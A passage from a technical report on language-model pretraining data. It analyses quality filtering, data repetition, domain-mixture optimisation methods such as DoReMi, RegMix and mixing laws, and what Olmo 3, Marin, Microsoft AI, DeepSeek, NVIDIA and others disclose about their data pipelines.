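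The calculation can't show whether saving the strict set for the end of training would help, because the repetition formula gives the same value whatever order the training data is in.

### Overfitting could bring the break-even point closer

The effective-token formula leaves out overfitting, which is a serious weakness when the break-even point is at 53 epochs. With t tokens per parameter, the overfitting penalty from Lovelace and colleagues, P × R × N/U, becomes

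P × R × (R + 1)/t

With strong weight decay, they estimated P at about 0.0071. Ten epochs would then raise loss by 0.032 at 20 tokens per parameter, but by only 0.001 at 600. At 53 epochs, the increases would be about 1 and 0.03. An increase of 1 would cancel the gain from any realistic filter, so under this formula the break-even point for a compute-optimal run would be far below 10²⁸ operations. Even an increase of 0.03 could outweigh a filter's benefit in a very long training run, when little reducible loss remains.

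Lovelace and colleagues tested at most 16 epochs and fitted the formula to models of up to about a billion parameters, so these penalties are extrapolations. Stronger weight decay could reduce them. When the team tripled the decay again, P fell to about 0.0008, but the loss from a single epoch rose considerably.

### Published models of the same trade-off

The closest published model is by Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They studied mixtures of scarce, valuable text and plentiful generic text in more than 2,000 training runs, and calculated effective tokens as

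(1 − h) × D + τ × T × [1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))]

Here h is the share of training tokens from the scarce set, T is the size of that set and r is the number of epochs over it. The constant τ corresponds to the factor of 3 above, and r₁ corresponds to R*. Their formula for loss also includes a penalty that rises with h.

They tested quality filtering by training models of about 100 million parameters on text ranked by DCLM's classifier, comparing a narrow band, between the 95th and 99th percentiles, with a broader one between the 90th and 99th. With the smallest datasets, the narrow band gave lower loss until about 5 billion training tokens, when the broader one overtook it. With five times as much text in each band, the broader one overtook it at about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much, the narrow band still gave lower loss when training ended at 30 billion.

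In the worked calculation, the break-even point moves in proportion to dataset size, so 5 billion would become 25 billion and then 50 billion. The measured crossover also moved later, but with the fivefold increase it came before 25 billion. Its timing is imprecise because the loss curves for the larger datasets nearly overlap. When Sedova and colleagues gave every band about the same number of tokens, the strictest always gave the lowest loss, which supports the idea that scarcity caused the crossover. But they measured loss on the text used to train the classifier, which favours strict filters.

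Their law is less reliable for quality filtering than for mixing languages. Its recommended share of scarce text was typically wrong by a factor of about 3 in the quality experiments, compared with 1.2 for German. Across all the experiments, using the recommended mix wasted a median of 26 percent of training tokens compared with the best mix. The three alternative formulas they tested wasted more.

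We can check the factor of 3 against the scaling law from Liu and colleagues. In their fit, a token in each quality band carries about 2.5 times as much information as a token in the band below. A token in the top tenth is therefore worth about 4.3 times the average token across their whole source, which is within the range of 2 to 5 tested above.

Their law also implies loosening the filter sooner than the two-band calculation does. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a 500-billion-token source, a 300-billion-token run would take 99 percent of its text from the top fifth of the source. A trillion-token run would take 78 percent from there and nearly all the rest from the next fifth. In the two-band calculation, text outside the top tenth isn't worth adding until the run is more than twice the size of the source. The best mix also depends on model size. For the 300-billion-token run, it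 takes 76 percent of its tokens from the top twentieth of the source for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but 55 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) added a quality parameter to a standard scaling law and tested it by corrupting text with controlled amounts of noise. Effective data fell less than proportionally as quality fell, and the models tolerated moderate corruption. A filter that doubled this measure of quality would therefore less than double the value of a token. But artificial noise is a poor substitute for the difference between a good web page and a mediocre one, so this result is weak evidence of how much a real filter would increase a token's value.

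None of these laws shows how the best threshold changes when text is plentiful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* estimates that the best share of text to keep rises from about 3 percent at 10²⁰ operations to 30 percent at 10²³, even without repetition, though *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* did not confirm the trend. If the trend is real, a token that passes a strict filter becomes less valuable as models grow, and a fixed factor of 3 overstates the gain at large budgets.

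## Separating the gain from reweighting domains

A developer who has chosen a quality filter still has to decide what share of the training run should come from each domain. These shares are the mixture weights. A domain can be a source, such as GitHub or Wikipedia, or a topic within web text, such as science or recipes. If domain i has weight pᵢ and the run lasts R tokens, the model trains on pᵢ × R tokens from that domain. The natural mix weights each domain in proportion to its size.

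Reweighting changes how much text comes from each domain without judging individual documents. A developer who doubles the weight of health pages takes twice as many of them, good and bad alike. But if all the domains come from one crawl, reweighting still selects from a fixed pool, so the ceiling already includes any compute it saves. Many published gains from mixing also include the benefit of adding code repositories and PDFs, which the ceiling excludes because they are outside the crawl.

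### Robust optimisation with a small model

An early automatic method comes from Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*. It looks for weights that keep any domain from falling too far behind:

1. Train a small reference model with default weights.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy. At each step, measure its excess loss on each domain, which is its loss minus the reference model's, counting negative values as zero.
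3. Multiply each domain's weight by e raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Domains with larger weights have more effect on the proxy's next update.
4. Average the weights over the whole proxy run, and train the large model with that average.

If two domains have equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, one step changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. The update uses excess loss because raw loss would favour text that no model can predict well. Excess loss is high only where the reference model does better than the proxy, so the proxy can still improve there.

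Xie and colleagues trained two 280-million-parameter models to choose how heavily to weight each of the Pile's 22 domains, then used those weights to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 105 billion tokens. Average accuracy on five tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the Pile's default weights. The model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, which the team reports as a 2.6-fold saving. The two small runs took 8 percent as much compute as the large one, so the net saving was about 2.2-fold.

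The Pile's creators chose its default weights by judgement. DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11 to 61 percent and cut arXiv and PubMed Central from more than 10 percent each to less than half a percent. Since the Pile also did much worse than OpenWebText in the earlier comparison of public datasets, a good part of the saving probably comes from correcting a poor starting mix. The effect was smaller on GLaM, a dataset with only eight domains.

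Reweighting also lowered the loss on all 22 domains, including those that had most of their text cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, so moving tokens to the domains in between can improve it on every domain. Strict quality filters, by contrast, tend to raise the loss on ordinary web text.

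A method like this depends heavily on its one proxy model. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) says a good proxy must resemble the main model as closely as possible in design, training settings and data. Later methods use many small training runs to predict how performance depends on the domain weights.

### Regression on many small runs

*RegMix* (2024) trains hundreds of small models, each with its own fixed domain weights. One model's training data was 55 percent general web text, another's was 47 percent arXiv papers, and another's was 41 percent Stack Exchange posts. A regression model then learns to predict a model's performance from its domain weights, and a search finds the weights with the best predicted performance.

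RegMix's main experiment used 17 domains of the Pile and 512 proxy models, each with 1 million parameters and 1 billion training tokens, according to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026). By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, the 512 runs together took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1 percent of what the two small DoReMi runs took. However, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) found in *Olmix* that the models in RegMix's public code have closer to 15 million parameters, which would make the total about 15 times higher.

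Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, adapted RegMix to web text, which doesn't come divided into domains. They defined 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers on its labels. Topic and format were nearly independent, so they optimised the two sets of weights separately and multiplied them.

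For each set of domains, they trained 512 proxy models with 50 million parameters and looked for the weights that gave the lowest loss on correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag. They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens of rule-cleaned, deduplicated web text. Reweighting topics raised the average score on nine tasks from 51.6 to 53.7, reweighting formats raised it to 53.4, and doing both raised it to 54.6.

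The text mixes for the two target benchmarks were very different. The MMLU mix was weighted towards science pages and academic writing, and the HellaSwag mix towards tutorials and pages about home and hobbies. The guide to mending a bicycle tyre would probably appear more often in the HellaSwag mix and less often in the MMLU mix.

### Fitted mixing laws

A mixing law fixes the formula in advance, so it needs fewer runs than a flexible regression. The version that Chen and colleagues recommend predicts the loss on task i as

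lossᵢ = cᵢ + exp(aᵢ₁p₁ + aᵢ₂p₂ + … + aᵢₘpₘ)

where cᵢ is the loss that no mix can remove and each coefficient a measures how one domain affects the task. Suppose the coefficient for software pages is −2 on a coding task and the other domains have coefficients of 0. Raising the share of software pages from 5 to 20 percent then multiplies the removable loss by e^(−0.3), or 0.74.

This formula comes from Data Mixing Laws, which used 20 runs to fit weights for seven domains. Chen and colleagues tested it against the alternatives on 24 topics within DCLM-Baseline. With 128 proxy runs, it produced the best mix for a 1-billion-parameter model. RegMix's regression method needed more than 118 runs to fit the data well, and simple power laws did better with only 25. The number of runs required grew in proportion to the number of domains, at about three runs per domain.

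In their largest test, Chen and colleagues optimised the weights of 64 domains, including web topics, programming languages and academic PDFs. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the best learned mix took about 20,000 steps to match the performance that the natural mix reached after 61,000, a 3.05-fold saving. This was the best of three attempts. Many of the 52 tasks test coding and mathematics, while the natural mix is mostly ordinary web text, so some of the gain comes from matching the sources to the tests.

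The search for this mix took 272 proxy runs, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a quarter of the compute for the 1-billion-parameter run. Including it would lower the net saving to about 1.75-fold. For a run the size of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, the same search would equal less than a thousandth of the training compute.

| Method | Baseline | Reported gain | Scale of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
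| DoReMi | The Pile's default weights | 2.6 times fewer steps, 6.5 points | 8 billion parameters, 105 billion tokens |
| RegMix, as adapted by Wettig and colleagues | Natural mix of rule-cleaned web text | 3.0 points | 1 billion parameters, 29 billion tokens |
| Mixing law, as used by Chen and colleagues | Natural mix of 64 domains | 3.05 times fewer steps | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |

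The savings in training steps are measured at a fixed model size, so they overstate the compute multiplier in the same way as the token savings described earlier.

### How Olmo 3 and Marin set their weights

The *Olmo 3* team used the procedure from *Olmix* in three rounds because its datasets were not all ready at the same time. Each proxy model had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens. The first round set the weights of 24 web topics and the main sources. The second set the shares of programming languages within the code data, and the third added 24 topics of academic PDFs. In each later round, the team treated the existing mix as a single domain with frozen proportions, which reduced the number of runs.

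The final mix differs a good deal from the pool:

| Source | Share of pool | Share of training mix | Tokens used per token in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87% | 76% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 10% | 14% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages (FineMath) | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

Within web text, the optimised weights strongly favoured science, mathematics and software. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, they lowered the average loss on 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte compared with the natural mix. Loss rose on 13 of the tasks, by at most 0.035 bits per byte. The team found these weights using DCLM-Baseline because its own web pool was still unfinished, and expected the preferences to carry over to that pool.

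The quality filter works within each topic. The team divided every topic into 20 quality bands and gave each topic its own repetition curve, under which better bands appear more often, up to seven times. In one example, the bottom 40 percent of documents is dropped and the top 5 percent appears seven times. A topic's mixture weight determines its total number of tokens, so the quality threshold is looser in topics that are weighted more heavily.

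Marin's Datakit, which Held described in September 2026, combines filtering and mixing in one calculation. After deduplication, it sorts Marin's collection of open data into 200 buckets, based on 40 topics and five quality bands, with separate quality thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. The team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments, about five per bucket, which is the same ratio that the Olmo 3 team used. They then fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the bucket weights. Depending on the experiments' results, the regression can give a mediocre page about chemistry more weight than an excellent page about celebrities, or the reverse.

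*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's largest model, which has 535 billion parameters, finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. The domain weights changed during the run, first in an update to the data mix and later in a second phase. Commercial developers also adjust their domain weights. For example, Poolside's *laguna m1 xs2 technical report* describes mixture tuning for models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

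### How much mixing adds to a quality filter

If a filter and a set of mixture weights saved compute independently, their combined compute multiplier would be the product of their separate multipliers. Wettig and colleagues provide a good test because they trained models with the filter alone, the weights alone, and both together. To combine them, they used the mixture weights to set how many tokens each domain supplied, then took the documents that the filter scored highest in each domain.

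Their results are in benchmark points. If the score rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute, two compute savings multiply if and only if their gains in points add. Mixing alone added 3.0 points and DCLM's classifier alone added 3.5, so together they would have added 6.5 if the savings multiplied, but they added 4.5. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the separate gains summed to 5.6 and the combined gain was 4.6.

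The next table expresses these gains as rough compute multipliers, assuming that the 3.5-point gain from DCLM's classifier corresponds to the 2.6-fold saving estimated earlier for the same classifier on similar text. The third column leaves out MMLU and HellaSwag, the two benchmarks that the mixture weights were tuned for.

| Training data | Nine-task average | Average of the seven other tasks | Rough multiplier |
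|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-cleaned web text | 51.6 | 53.8 | 1 |
| With mixing | 54.6 | 57.0 | 2.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2 | 56.8 | 2.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier with mixing | 56.2 | 58.4 | 3.5 |
| DCLM's classifier | 55.1 | 57.6 | 2.6 |
| DCLM's classifier with mixing | 56.1 | 58.3 | 3.4 |

On this estimate, mixing cuts compute by a factor of 2.3 by itself but only about 1.3 on top of DCLM's classifier. On the seven untargeted tasks, the extra factor is closer to 1.2. Multiplying the separate gains would give a total of 5.9 instead of 3.4. The models are small and a one-point difference could be partly noise, but the overlap appears with both classifiers.

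The gains from filtering and from reweighting domains overlap because a quality filter implicitly changes the domain mix. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, raises the share of science and history and lowers the share of entertainment. To measure this effect, Wettig and colleagues recorded the shares of topics and formats in each filtered dataset, then drew random documents from the unfiltered text in the same proportions. The new datasets had the filter's domain mix but not its selection of documents within each domain.

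The domain mix alone reproduced 84 percent of the gain in the nine-task average for FineWeb-Edu's classifier but only 35 percent for DCLM's, so most of the benefit of DCLM's filter comes from choosing better documents within each domain. A filter's total saving therefore gives little indication of how well it separates good pages from bad ones on the same subject.

FineWeb-Edu's implicit domain mix also harmed general language modelling much less than the full filter did. The mix alone raised the loss on held-out web text by 0.06 nats per token, compared with about 0.19 for the full filter. It still produced more than four-fifths of the filter's benchmark gain.

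Most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's classifier already came from changing the mix of domains, but optimising the domain weights still added more to it than to the other classifier, because its own mix suited some tasks and hurt others. Its HellaSwag score was 56.0, below the 57.5 of unfiltered text. The optimised weights raised that score to 62.5 and left MMLU almost unchanged. When both classifiers used the same weights, their average scores were practically equal.

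Reweighting domains can add more to a strict filter when the benchmarks emphasize subjects that the filter leaves underrepresented. The Olmo 3 team gained 0.056 bits per byte by reweighting DCLM-Baseline, which had already passed DCLM's classifier, but many of the team's tests were in mathematics and code. For a ceiling measured on general English benchmarks, a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 is a better estimate of what reweighting adds to DCLM's classifier. This factor is part of the ceiling, because a perfect choice of documents would also produce the best domain mix.

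### How supply limits the weights

A small domain can't fill a large share of a long run without heavy repetition, as *LinMix* (2026) also points out. If a domain has N unique tokens and the developer allows at most k epochs, its weight in a run of R tokens can be at most

p ≤ kN/R

With a limit of four epochs, a domain with 50 billion unique tokens, such as a collection of good mathematics pages, can supply at most 200 billion tokens. That is 1.3 percent of a 15-trillion-token run. If proxy runs recommended a weight of 10 percent for the domain, the developer would need 1.5 trillion tokens from it, or 30 epochs.

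| Training run | Largest weight for the domain |
|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens (a proxy run) | No limit |
| 1 trillion | 20% |
| 6 trillion | 3.3% |
| 15 trillion | 1.3% |
| 30 trillion | 0.7% |

The same formula limits how far any domain can rise above its natural share. If the whole pool holds T tokens, a domain's natural share is N/T, and its weight can be at most kT/R times that. With a limit of four epochs, this factor is about 5 for an 18-trillion-token run on Marin's 23 trillion tokens, but only 1.01 for a 15-trillion-token run on DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion. In the second case, the developer would have to train on nearly every document four times, so the mix would be almost exactly the natural one. Mixing would then save almost nothing, even if it had produced a large gain in a small experiment.

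When Chen and colleagues allowed unlimited repetition, their method put a lot of weight on software development. With a limit of two epochs, that weight fell and the weight on literature rose, probably because the more useful domains had run out. Applying the limit when choosing the final weights worked better than applying it to the proxy runs. Proxy models that never train on extreme mixes provide less information about what each domain contributes.

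The limit of four epochs is a rule of thumb, since repeated text loses value gradually. The Olmo 3 team allowed roughly four to seven. Their pool has only 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so filling 2.6 percent of a 5.9-trillion-token mix required repeating them. At the same rate of repetition, these pages would fill about 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token run.

### Whether the weights transfer to large runs

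Regression methods assume that if one mix beats another in small models, it will also do so in large ones. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small and a large model on each mix and comparing how the mixes ranked at each size. The rankings from proxy models with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those from 1-billion-parameter models. With proxies of 15 million parameters or more, the correlation was about 0.9.

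A correlation of 0.9 is enough to separate good mixes from bad ones, but not necessarily to find the best one. Chen and colleagues chose the weights with the best predicted score for a 30-million-parameter model, but weights somewhat closer to the natural mix did better for a 1-billion-parameter model. The predicted optimum evidently reflected errors in the regression or effects specific to small models.

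DoReMi shows a similar pattern. Weights from a 280-million-parameter proxy worked well for a model about 30 times larger. But with a 1-billion-parameter proxy, the largest increase in weight went to OpenWebText instead of general web text. Xie and colleagues suggest that several sets of weights may work well. If so, the recommended weights can change while the saving stays fairly stable.

The gap in scale between real runs and their proxies is much larger than in these tests. The pretraining run for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model used about two million times as much compute as one of its proxy runs. Wettig and colleagues say it is uncertain how well their domain weights transfer across model sizes. The scaling law for quality bands described earlier predicts that the best mix changes with model size.

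Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that Marin's 535-billion-parameter run was matching its loss predictions shortly after launch. This is good evidence that small runs can predict the loss of a large one, but weaker evidence about the mixture weights, because testing those would take a second large run with different weights.

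## Inferring how frontier developers filter their data

The Olmo 3 and Marin teams publish their datasets, so anyone can count what their filters kept. Most developers of the largest models publish much less. Their filters matter for the ceiling because a developer that already selects better text than DCLM's pipeline does can save less compute by improving its filters.

OpenAI used to publish much of this information. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 described a classifier that compared Common Crawl pages with curated text, and reported that filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. It also listed how often each source appeared during training. Training covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did not explain how the company built its dataset.

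### Microsoft AI's count

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, gives the most complete recent count. The model it describes has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Most of the web pages came from the company's own crawler, which fetched about 1.2 trillion. Policy rules and blocklists reduced these to 794 billion, exact deduplication to 423 billion, and near deduplication to 190 billion, of which 73.4 billion were in English. A quality model then scored each page for properties such as factual accuracy, educational value and information density, and the company discarded the bottom 70 percent of English pages. Rules about word counts, punctuation and similar features removed most of the rest, leaving 4.6 billion pages of general English text. The same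 steps produced another 2.8 billion from Common Crawl.

The combined filter is strict, since the 4.6 billion pages are only about 6 percent of the English pages that survived deduplication. The 70 percent cut is smaller than the one at DCLM's classifier stage, which discards 90 percent. Some of the missing pages may have gone into separate collections for science, mathematics and code, which have their own filters.

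The next table gives the resulting supply and how much of it the model used.

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
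| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Total | 29.2 | 30.0 | 1.03 |

The 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text are about seven times the estimated unique text in DCLM-Baseline. If they correspond to the 7.4 billion pages above, the average page has about 1,100 tokens, close to the average in DCLM's pool. More than 60 percent of the pages came from the company's own crawl, so the company obtained a large supply without filtering loosely.

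The model then used only 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text, so a shortage of such text didn't force Microsoft AI to repeat it or loosen its filter. Some of the text could still have been repeated despite the average of 0.55 epochs, because the company sorts web pages into quality bins and the number of epochs varies between datasets.

General web text makes up only 15 percent of the run, but web pages supplied more of the training text than that. The company also extracted about 1.4 trillion tokens of science and mathematics from web pages in English and other languages. If the model trained on these tokens as often as on the other text in their categories, web pages supplied about a quarter of the run, not counting web pages about code.

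The mix also reflects what the company wanted the model to do. It chose the mix to minimise loss on nearly 40 held-out test sets, with half the total weight on coding and a tenth on general knowledge. A developer with other priorities might use far more ordinary web text from the same supply.

### Microsoft's tests of its data

Microsoft AI evaluates changes by their "efficiency gain", its term for a compute multiplier. The two examples it published are both changes to the network's design. It doesn't report the efficiency gain from its quality model or from deduplication, so even this detailed account doesn't show how much compute its filters saved.

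The company does describe how it tries to keep small-scale data experiments realistic. It reduces the size of each source in a small run so that the model repeats the source about as often as it would in the full run. Otherwise a small, high-quality source would look better than it is, because a short run would not exhaust it.

In an earlier experiment, Microsoft AI compared a training mix that emphasised science with one that was about half code. In small runs, the science mix gave lower loss on a held-out science test. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mix for about 20 trillion tokens. The science mix led at first, but the code mix overtook it on the same test midway through training.

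Two sources probably caused the reversal. They contained high-quality science text but had more near-duplicates and less variety than the others. They made up 11.8 percent of the science mix and 0.3 percent of the code mix. Microsoft AI suggests that they helped smaller models but were less useful at larger scales. This is a hypothesis, since the company changed many other weights at the same time. In later studies it paid more attention to scaling, and the same candidate mix was best at every scale it tested.

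Microsoft also reports that thorough deduplication consistently improved its models. Hugging Face found little benefit from removing duplicates across crawls, and Fang and colleagues found that pages with many copies tend to be better. Microsoft's models are much larger and train for longer, so repeated text may hurt them more. Without published measurements, it is hard to tell whether scale explains the difference.

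### What other technical reports disclose

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. DeepSeek removed batches of automatically generated and templated pages, partly to avoid model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. It also collected more multilingual text and more long documents, such as scientific papers. For most processing steps, the report refers readers to the description of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.

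Those statements establish that DeepSeek filters web pages and what kind of page it targets, but they don't give a retention rate, a threshold or the share of web text in the corpus. The near match between corpus size and training length is only weak evidence of a single pass. Microsoft's model, for example, trained on 30 trillion tokens from a supply of 29.2 trillion, an average of 1.03 epochs. Yet at least 13 trillion of those training tokens, or 44 percent, were repeats, mostly of code and science, while much of the web and multilingual text went unused.

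NVIDIA provides more detail about its mix. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 55 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens in two phases. The first used 15 trillion tokens chosen for diversity, and the second used 5 trillion chosen for quality. Filtered and synthetic web text supplied about 49 percent of the first phase and 38 percent of the second, or roughly 9 trillion tokens in all. This includes original pages from the medium, medium-high and high quality bands, and rewritten versions of medium- and high-quality pages. The report's description of the mix doesn't give separate totals for original and rewritten text, so the 9 trillion figure can't be used to estimate a filter's retention rate.

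Meta's and Alibaba's reports fall in between. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), which summarises other developers' reports, states that Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, of which about half were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. It also states that Alibaba increased its corpus from 7 trillion to 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 gives a figure of 36 trillion.

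The table below lists what the main reports state about pretraining data. "Not stated" means the report's account of pretraining data gives no answer, though the developer may still have taken the step.

| Model | Training tokens | Quality classifier | Deduplication | Repetition | Synthetic text | Web crawler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | Compares pages with curated text | Near copies | Listed by source | Not stated | Mostly Common Crawl |
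| Llama 3 (2024) | 15.6 trillion | Several, some trained on an earlier Llama model's judgements | Addresses, documents and lines | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | Labels for educational value, subject and safety | Not stated | Not stated | Trillions of tokens | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 32 and 33 trillion | Not stated, though it removes generated and templated pages | Refers to DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
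| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Quality bands | Refers to earlier reports | Not stated | Yes, combined with filtered web text | Mostly Common Crawl |
| Microsoft AI | 30 trillion, then 3.55 trillion in a later stage | Removes the bottom 70 percent of English pages | Exact, near, template and semantic copies | Listed by source, at most 8 times per dataset | None by choice | Its own, plus Common Crawl |

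Smaller developers sometimes disclose more about synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. DatologyAI curated the data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens out of 19.7 trillion, and synthetic text reached 64 percent of the mix in later phases.

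### What a 30-trillion-token run implies

No strictly filtered open set of English web text holds 30 trillion tokens, so a training run of that length can't be a single pass over one such set. The developer may have used a looser filter, repeated some text, or added other languages, code, private sources or generated text, but we can't tell which from the total alone.

If source i has Uᵢ unique tokens and the model reads it kᵢ times on average, the total is

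D = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + k₃U₃ + …

If a developer publishes only D, every term on the right is unknown. The table shows how many epochs of three web datasets would be needed for a run of 33 trillion tokens, like that of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. The first two shares come from Microsoft's and NVIDIA's mixes, though NVIDIA's share includes synthetic web text.

| Web text's share of the run | Web tokens needed (trillions) | Epochs of DCLM-Baseline (3.8 trillion) | Epochs of Microsoft's web text (8.1 trillion) | Epochs of Atlantic-CC (17.1 trillion) |
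|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 46% | 15 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 33 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |

With a 15 percent share, a developer could use a filter as strict as DCLM's and repeat its output only slightly. Even with a 46 percent share, four epochs would be enough, and the repetition formula suggests that repeating data this much loses little value. A long training run is therefore weak evidence of loose filtering. The evidence is stronger if the developer also states that most of the tokens are unique English web text.

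Each explanation would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Disclosure that would support it | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Looser filters | Tokens kept from each quality band | NVIDIA trains on medium-quality pages |
| Repetition | Unique and training tokens for each source | Microsoft's model reads its code 2.2 times on average |
| Other languages | Token shares by language | Llama 3 uses 8 percent multilingual text |
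| Code | Token shares by type of text | Code supplies 55 percent of Microsoft's run |
| Private sources | Size of the developer's own crawl and licensed collections | Microsoft crawled 1.2 trillion pages |
| Generated text | Synthetic tokens, separate from original ones | DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens |

These explanations affect the ceiling differently. If a developer loosened its filter because good text was scarce, selection was already becoming less valuable at its compute budget. If it relied on code and a private crawl, we can learn almost nothing from its token total about how much a better filter could save on Common Crawl. Generated text can also stretch the supply of web text, but the ceiling doesn't include that gain.

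Another complication is that developers count tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a run of about 12.5 trillion tokens with a tokenizer that can combine several words into one token. Any of the tokenizers the team compared it with would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. A reader who compared raw totals would underestimate the amount of text in this run by at least a sixth.

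Some developers also include repeated text in their token counts. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists about 23 trillion "effective" tokens for its first training phase, calculated by multiplying each dataset's token count by its number of epochs. This total counts repeated tokens in full, whereas the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues discounts them. The team warns that its counts are approximate because they come from several tokenizers.

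The same project took most of its web text from NVIDIA's public datasets. It repeated the high-quality and synthetic bands and excluded the large medium-quality band, which NVIDIA kept for its own model. Two developers can therefore use the same data source and classifier but apply very different thresholds.

### Closed models

Developers of closed models usually describe their data in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 lists public web text, private data from other companies, data from users who agreed to its use, and data the company generated itself. It mentions deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 also mentions filtering for data quality. These statements make it very likely that both companies use some kind of quality filter, but they don't include a retention rate, token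 total or number of epochs.

What open-weight developers do is not a reliable guide to what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI does, because open-weight developers don't agree with one another. Microsoft AI avoids text written by language models because it wants its model to learn from human knowledge and not from imitations of other models, whereas DatologyAI generated trillions of tokens of such text for Arcee.

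Open-weight reports are also not fully independent, because some developers train on the same data. About 70 percent of the Motif 3 corpus is NVIDIA's data, and the German-English model also relies heavily on it. If three developers report similar filters because they all downloaded the same dataset, their reports should count as one observation of filtering practice.

Compute disclosures are also weak evidence of how developers filter their data. Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which limits the product of parameters and tokens. Within that limit, a model with 100 billion active parameters could train on more than 160 trillion tokens. Since Anthropic publishes neither parameter nor token counts, the statement is compatible with either a small, strictly filtered dataset or a huge one.

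The EU's AI Act, one of two laws that now require some disclosure, obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for the summary covers the main public datasets, the names of the provider's crawlers, the most heavily used web domains, and whether the provider trained on synthetic data. Providers report the amount of text by choosing one of three broad bands, the highest of which is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so the 17-trillion-token Arcee run and the 33-trillion-token DeepSeek run would fall in the same band.

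California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system. They must state whether they cleaned or processed the data and why, and whether they used synthetic data, but they can give the number of data points as a general range. A developer could comply with the law without revealing how strict its filter is, so these summaries are more useful for identifying private crawlers and generated text than for measuring how much data developers filter out.

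Court records can provide firmer evidence about particular sources. In a June 2025 ruling in a copyright case, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The company had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. If each book holds 100,000 tokens, seven million would hold about 0.7 trillion, similar to Microsoft's supply of books and journals. The ruling supports the private-source explanation for long training runs. But Anthropic may not have trained on all of the books it acquired, and the ruling has little bearing on how the company filters web pages.

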